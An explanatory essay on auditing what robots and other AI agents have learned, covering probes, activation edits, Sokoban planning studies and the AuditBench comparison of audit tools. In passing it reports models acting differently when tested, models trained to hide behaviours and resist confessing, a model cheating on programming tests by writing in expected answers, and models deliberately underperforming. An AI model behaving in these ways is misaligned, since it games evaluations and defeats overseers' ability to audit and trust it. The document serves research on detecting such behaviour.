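These models reason in words and call ready-made skills, but a vision-language-action model that outputs motor commands may produce no reasoning that an auditor could check for suspicion. It could also behave differently in a test without having any concept of a test. Agent A in DeepMind's maze acted on the colour of the floor, and a robot could similarly learn to pull gently in kitchens that look like the manufacturer's laboratory. If every test took place in such kitchens, the auditor would never see it pull hard.

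### When a test result holds in use

Auditors can make this kind of mistake less likely by using the owner's tray and lighting, mixing the tests with ordinary jobs, and giving the robot its instructions in the form it will receive at home. They can also train a simple classifier to tell test images from images of everyday use. If the classifier succeeds, the robot might be able to tell them apart too, and the features the classifier relies on show auditors what to fix. Even if the classifier fails, a more capable network could still find a difference.

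The fourth premise doesn't hold in general. The candle results are a counterexample, and so is OpenVLA, which failed completely once an object was slightly further from its usual place. The premise is reasonable when the test scenes are a random sample of the robot's actual work, the inputs have the same form as in use, and nothing distinguishes a test from an ordinary job.

Under those conditions, the auditor can estimate how often the robot will fail and how it will usually respond to a mug on a tray. An attributed belief should also predict what the robot will do in situations that nobody has sampled. The evidence for such predictions gets weaker as the situation becomes less like the tests. The auditor needs a new sample if the owner moves house or the manufacturer updates the software.

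## Inspecting the network instead: what it adds, costs and misses

An auditor with access to the network's internals can examine them as well as the robot's behavior. They can record the network's activations with and without a mug on the tray, and train an activation probe to tell the two cases apart. Then, with the mug still in the camera image, they can change the activations to match those recorded without it, which is called an activation edit, and see whether the arm pulls faster. Together, probes and edits can test whether some internal state represents the mug and affects how the robot pulls.

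Li, Hopkins and colleagues started this line of work with *Emergent World Representations* (2022). They trained a small network of the kind used in language models to produce legal moves in the board game Othello. They could use a probe to read which pieces were where from the network's activations, and in some situations they could also control its moves by editing those activations.

### Reading plans in a box-pushing game

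Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) applied both steps to an agent that plays Sokoban in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*. In this puzzle, the player pushes four boxes onto four targets in an 8 × 8 grid, and a careless push can make the level unsolvable. The agent learned by reinforcement and has no separate prediction model. Its network has three layers, each of which stores 32 numbers for every square of the board.

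To read what the agent was planning, the researchers went through these steps:

1. They chose two things to look for at each square: the direction from which the agent will next step onto it, and the direction in which the agent will next push a box off it. In both cases the answer can be up, down, left, right or never.
2. They ran the agent for 3,000 episodes, saved its activations and labelled every square according to what the agent went on to do.
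3. They fitted a probe with 32 weights for each answer. The probe's score for answer k is w_k · g, where g is the 32 numbers at that square and w_k is the list of weights. The answer with the highest score wins.
4. They tested the probe on 1,000 episodes from a separate set of levels.
5. They fitted the same kind of probe to the board itself, to check whether a probe could work out the answers without the network's help.

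For box pushes, the probe on the second layer had an F1 score of 0.91 to 0.93 for each of the four directions. The probe given only the contents of the same board square scored zero for three directions and 0.31 for the fourth. Most squares never have a box pushed off them, so both probes scored high for "never" (0.99 and 0.96), and a single accuracy figure would have shown little of the difference between them.

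A single square of the board is a weak baseline, because the direction of a push depends on what surrounds the box. When the researchers gave both probes a 3 × 3 patch, the board probe improved to 0.40 to 0.42, but the network probe scored 0.93 to 0.94. The activations therefore contain information about future pushes that a simple probe can't get from the nearby squares.

The probe's output mixes the agent's plan with its expectations about the boxes. Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, found something closer to a pure expectation in another Sokoban network. They report that the weights linking the parts of the network that store future moves encode how each action changes a position, and they describe this as part of a learned transition model.

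### Making the agent take the long way round

A probe's success is only an association, so Bush and colleagues also edited the activations. To make the network represent answer k at a square, they added the probe's weights to the numbers there:

g′ = g + w_k

This always raises the probe's score for k by w_k · w_k, so a changed reading at that square is not evidence of any effect on the agent. The test is whether the agent then behaves differently.

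They designed 200 levels in which the agent could walk either a short or a long way to the boxes, and 200 in which it could push a box along a short or a long route. Left alone, it takes the short one. The researchers added "never" to the squares on the short route and the appropriate direction to the first square of the long one. An edit succeeded if the agent then solved the level the long way. For comparison, they added random vectors of similar size. These are the success rates, in per cent:

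| Layer edited | Agent's path, probe weights | Agent's path, random | Box's route, probe weights | Box's route, random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.6 | 33.7 | 56.2 | 31.5 |
| 2 | 90.1 | 29.8 | 72.7 | 30.9 |
| 3 | 98.8 | 27.8 | 80.6 | 4.1 |

Random vectors changed the agent's path about 30% of the time, and some worked much better than others, so disturbing the short route in almost any way may sometimes be enough to make the agent avoid it. The result for boxes in the third layer is more convincing because random vectors rarely worked there.

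A further test used 200 levels in which the obvious first push blocked a corridor that the agent needed later. The agent solved none of them unless the researchers made it wait before its first move, which gave the network more time to compute. Some edits let it solve such levels without waiting. An edit that only damaged the network would be unlikely to do this, so the result is good evidence that the plans the probe reads guide the agent's moves. Marking a new direction for the box helped in the third layer, but did no better than a random vector in the second.

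### Probing robots in new scenes

Unlike the Sokoban agent, which always sees the same kind of grid, a household robot moves between kitchens, so a probe is much more useful if it still works in scenes it wasn't trained on.

In *Probing a Vision-Language-Action Model for Symbolic States*, Lu, Li and colleagues (2025) trained probes on each of the 33 layers of OpenVLA, one of the models that failed when testers moved objects from their usual places. The probes predicted whether statements such as "the bowl is on the plate" were true, and accuracy was above 0.90 at most layers. Training and test episodes were separate, but they all came from ten tasks with the same objects, and only two bowls changed position between tasks. The probes may have learned little more than how far the arm had got through its routine, which would be enough to predict when a bowl leaves the table. The researchers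 also didn't balance the labels, so a probe that always outputs "false" would be 97% accurate on a statement that is true in 3% of frames.

A better test would use scenes where the bowl has moved and the arm reaches for its old position. If a probe located the bowl correctly, the network would contain the right information but fail to use it. If the probe gave the old position, the network might never have encoded the bowl's new position, although the probe could also be wrong.

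*Where Predictive Supervision Goes Shapes What VLA Policies Learn* (2026) comes closer to this test. It reports how accurately probes read an object's position after testers moved the object, on tasks left out of the probes' training. The R² scores for four versions of a model ranged from 0.41 to 0.55, where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than always guessing the average. On one group of tasks, where each new task also had a new scene and new objects, the baseline version's scores were negative, meaning its probes did worse than guessing the average.

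The same paper also probed for how far an object would move in the next 16 steps. Across 12 trained models, the quality of this reading correlated with success on tasks with moved objects, with a coefficient of 0.82. Two training methods produced nearly equal readings of current position but different readings of future movement, so a network that encodes an object's position may not encode its future movement.

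Molinari, Nevali and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent World Representations in OpenVLA*, also looked for expectations about change. Their probes predicted the difference between successive states more accurately from OpenVLA's activations than from their baselines, and they conclude that OpenVLA has an internal world model. Both findings could also arise because the robot causes most of the changes it sees. A probe that picks up the robot's next action could predict much of what will move, even if the network does not represent that action's consequences.

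Xu (2026), in *Do VLAs Understand and Adapt to the Objects They Handle*, trained probes on seven vision-language-action models and tested them on the 20% of objects held out from the probes' training. Using the activations for the words that name each object, a probe could pick the heavier of two objects about 69% of the time and the more expensive one about 80% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. Robot training had made weight harder to read from these activations but easier to read from those for the camera image.

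Some internal patterns may carry over to new scenes better than these probes. *Sparse Feature Policy Unlearning Mitigates State Hallucination in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) uses sparse autoencoders, which split activations into many features without needing a list of concepts. Similar features across different tasks and scenes became active around failures the paper calls state hallucinations. An auditor could check whether those features are active when a robot closes its gripper on a bottle that is no longer there.

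### Steering an arm is not the same as changing a belief

Activation edits also work on robots. In *Mechanistic Interpretability for Steering Vision-Language-Action Models* (2025), Häon, Stocking and colleagues used them to change the behaviour of OpenVLA in simulation and π0 on a physical arm, without retraining either model. *Observing and Controlling Features in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) proposes linear probes and edits for features such as how the arm moves, how it grips and which object it handles.

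An edit that makes the arm move higher shows how the network controls height. To test a belief about the mug, the auditor must add the pattern for "a mug is on the tray" and check whether the robot both pulls more slowly and reaches for the tray when told to fetch the mug. If the pattern only slows the arm, it could be affecting speed directly rather than through a belief about the mug.

The effect of an edit also depends on the situation, because the same change in action can have different results in different states (*The Linear Representation Hypothesis for Vision-Language-Action Models*, 2026). Lowering the hand by five centimetres might set a mug down gently in one scene and crush a paper cup in another. In *Closed-Loop Neural Activation Control in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026), a constant edit raised the height of the movement but didn't produce a high task success rate. The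 paper therefore trains a controller that adjusts the edit as the robot moves.

### What probes and edits cost

All of this requires white-box access, so an auditor with a sealed robot can't even begin unless the manufacturer cooperates.

The auditor also needs labels. Lu, Li and colleagues defined 224 statements about objects for their ten tasks and wrote functions that checked them in the simulator. A real kitchen has no such functions, so somebody has to label the recordings or install extra sensors. Xu had a language model, GPT-4.1, compare objects by name. One of the datasets has 200 objects, so asking about every pair in both orders comes to 39,800 questions for each property, such as weight. The labels agreed with measured weights about 84% of the time.

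The tester also has to choose the concepts in advance, and a poor choice can make probes miss information that the network contains. In the original Othello study, linear probes did badly at reading whether pieces were black or white. Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg found, in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (2023), that linear probes worked when the labels were "mine" and "yours". A tester who used linear probes with only the black and white labels might have concluded that the network kept no clear record of the board.

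Software updates add further work, because they can change how a network represents things. When Bush and colleagues studied their agent at different points in its training, they collected new data and fitted new probes each time. Their labels also depended on what the agent did, which changed as it learned.

Once a probe works, a single pull of the tray gives a reading for every labelled property at every time step, whereas a behavioural test can take hundreds of runs to answer one question.

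### What a good reading can still get wrong

A probe can detect information that the agent never uses. To test whether robots use an object's weight, Xu followed the probes with an input-level intervention. In a simulator, Xu added the weight of realistic contents to containers and indicated the change in the instruction or the image. The model π0.5 put a white mug on a plate when the mug had its original weight of 16.5 grams. When the mug appeared full of coffee and weighed 186.1 grams, it fell from the gripper.

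Six models attempted 23 such tasks, and most lifted the heavier objects much as they had lifted the originals. The three that changed their movements were responding to the new wording or the changed pixels, and none lifted heavier objects more slowly, as people do. Although information about weight was readable to some degree, the robots didn't reliably act on it.

This doesn't prove that the robots ignored the coffee's extra weight, because they may never have represented it. The probes tested whether the robots represented which kinds of object are usually heavier, whereas the edit made one particular object heavier than usual. The simulator also calculates weight from size alone, so nothing in the robots' training there linked coffee to extra weight. Running the same probe on a full and an empty mug would help to show whether the robots represented the difference.

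Edits have a different weakness because their results depend on how strong they are. When Bush and colleagues multiplied their edits by a strength factor, weak edits had little effect and very strong ones succeeded less often than moderate ones. They attribute the drop at high strength to activations that the network never normally produces. As with the copied patch in a video model, the tester then sees a reaction to something unnatural. Editing more squares helped when the edits were weak but made things worse when they were strong. Auditors should therefore report results for a range of strengths, not only the one that worked best.

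Several explanations can also fit the same activations. In Othello, one probe detects "black" and another detects "mine", and either can describe the same board correctly. In a kitchen, heavy mugs are often ceramic and light ones plastic, so a probe trained to detect weight may be detecting material instead. This is a real risk because Xu's probes detect material more easily than weight. Probing therefore has the same underdetermination problem as behavioural testing, although in this case the auditor can at least test a ceramic mug and a plastic one that weigh the same.

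### Asking about goals or looking inside

Richens and colleagues compare methods that inspect the network with their own, which has an agent choose between goals. Their method needs no activations or labelled states, and the same procedure works for any agent that meets the theorem's conditions, whereas a probe is fitted to one agent in one environment.

When a probe is trained on labels, it is unclear whether the world model is in the agent, in the probe or in both together. This is a bigger concern for the Othello study's non-linear probe, which can do more computation itself, than for a Sokoban probe that has 160 weights and far outperforms the same probe applied directly to the board. Many probes also read only the present state of the world, such as where the mug is, whereas an agent's choices between goals reveal what it expects an action to do.

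In other cases, probes can work better than judging an agent by its choices. A robot might have an accurate expectation of how often the mug falls but be bad at planning a long series of pulls. It would then choose poorly between goals, and an auditor who relied on those choices might miss what it had learned. Richens and colleagues acknowledge that probes may succeed in such cases.

They also object to using activation edits as evidence of a world model. Researchers usually say that an edit has changed a network's representation of the world when the agent then acts as it would if the world itself had changed. This assumes that the agent responds sensibly to such changes. Richens and Everitt had already shown that an agent able to adapt to enough changes in its environment must have learned a causal model of it. Treating consistent responses to edits as proof of a world model therefore risks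 assuming that the agent already has one.

The objection is weaker against the Sokoban experiment. Bush and colleagues specified which route the agent should take after each edit, and the agent could have taken another route or failed the level. Its taking the intended route is evidence about that plan, though it can't establish that the agent has a complete model of Sokoban. Failed edits are harder to interpret. If an auditor adds the pattern thought to represent "a mug is on the tray" and the arm doesn't slow down, the pattern may not represent the mug, or the robot may represent the mug but pull every tray the same way.

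### Audits with and without access to internals

Researchers have compared black-box and white-box audits directly, but on language models. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) used 56 models, each trained to have one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering users or subtly favouring Russia's interests. The researchers also trained the models not to confess. An AI investigator questioned each model with the help of different tools, then made ten guesses about the hidden behaviour, and succeeded if any guess was right.

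| Tools available to the investigator | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Ordinary chat | 35.5% |
| Chat, plus continuing pieces of text | 58.0% |
| Chat, plus writing the user's next message | 53.2% |
| Chat, plus completing a reply that the tester has begun | 51.6% |
| Chat, plus activation edits meant to increase honesty | 22.3% |

The three best tools need no access to the model's internals. The five white-box tools, which do, raised average success from 40.2% to 46.9% on models that had learned their behaviour from written descriptions and had the milder training against confessing. On models trained more strongly against confessing, the white-box tools scored 3.5 to 3.8 percentage points below ordinary chat.

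The results may reflect the choice of prompts as much as the value of looking inside the network. The best black-box tools used a second AI model to write many varied prompts, and without that help they scored no higher than ordinary chat. Several of the white-box tools instead used a fixed set of 50 general prompts, which may never have triggered the hidden behaviour.

Access to internals also doesn't help if the investigator can't interpret what it finds. One model had learned to cheat on programming problems by writing the expected test answers into its code. A sparse autoencoder revealed a feature related to the format of competitive programming problems, but the investigator kept asking general questions and missed the cheating.

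Sheshadri and colleagues also summarise earlier auditing games, in which teams of people looked for a planted behaviour without knowing what it was. In a 2025 game by Marks and colleagues, three of four teams found a hidden objective. In another game that year, by Taylor and colleagues, black-box access wasn't enough to identify models that deliberately underperformed on tests. Black-box methods may therefore work well for finding a habit that the right prompt brings out, but badly for detecting a model that hides what it can do.

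Little of this transfers directly to robots. The most successful tool had models continue a text, and it worked best on models that had learned their behaviour from documents. A robot that outputs only motor commands can't write out what it was trained on. Planted behaviours may also be unusually easy to find inside a network, because the narrow training that instils them leaves readable traces in the activations. A false expectation about mugs that a robot picked up over thousands of ordinary demonstrations might leave no such traces.

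### Using edited scenes and probes together

Edited scenes can supply what probes most need, which is labelled examples that differ in only one respect. Sheshadri and colleagues already build some of their activation edits from pairs of contrasting prompts. With a robot, the auditor could put the mug on the tray in one image and beside it in the other, run the network on both and average the differences over N pairs:

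d = (1/N) Σ_i (g_i,on − g_i,beside)

Here g_i,on and g_i,beside are the activations for the two images in pair i. The auditor knows the labels because they made the edits. Both images show the same arm position and stage of the task, so neither can reveal the label, as they might have done in the study by Lu, Li and colleagues. The pairs should cover many mugs, trays and kitchens, and the auditor should test d in a kitchen that doesn't appear in any of the pairs. If an editing program moved the mug, the smudges it left should appear in both images. Otherwise, d may represent the smudges.

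The auditor can then add d to the activations for an empty tray. If the robot pulls more slowly, as it does when it sees a real mug there, the results of the two interventions support each other. If only the real mug slows it down, d may have missed the representation that affects the robot's speed or been added at the wrong strength. *What do VLM-Based Vision-Language Navigation Models Rely on* (2026) similarly combines the methods for agents that follow spoken or written directions, using input changes to find what affects a decision and activation edits to examine the network further.

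Probes can also suggest which inputs to try. *AuditBench* includes a group of models biased against AI regulation. Using chat alone, the investigator found this bias in one of the models in 1 of 16 runs. When a sparse autoencoder revealed features about regulation and criticism of government, the investigator asked about AI policy and found the bias in 8 of 16 runs. With each of two of the best black-box tools, it found the bias in 15 of 16, so the internal clue was useful but not essential.

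In the Sokoban study, the agent's behavior and a probe of its network support the same explanation. Bush and colleagues built levels in which the agent had to avoid blocking a corridor, and varied the corridor's length. To solve at least half of the levels, the agent needed no extra waiting time when the corridor was 2 squares long, but three extra steps when it was 14. One would expect this if the agent searches backwards from the corridor's far end. In the examples they examined with a probe, the planned path did grow backwards from that end while the agent waited.

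The researchers also removed a wall partway through some levels, opening a shorter route for a box. In three of their five examples, the probe showed the plan switching to the new route. In the other two, the old plan remained, and the researchers suggest that the agent may treat some routes as finished and stop searching. Someone who only watched the agent push the box the long way round would have had little reason to think of this explanation. An auditor could test it with another input edit, removing the wall before and after the planned route reaches its target.
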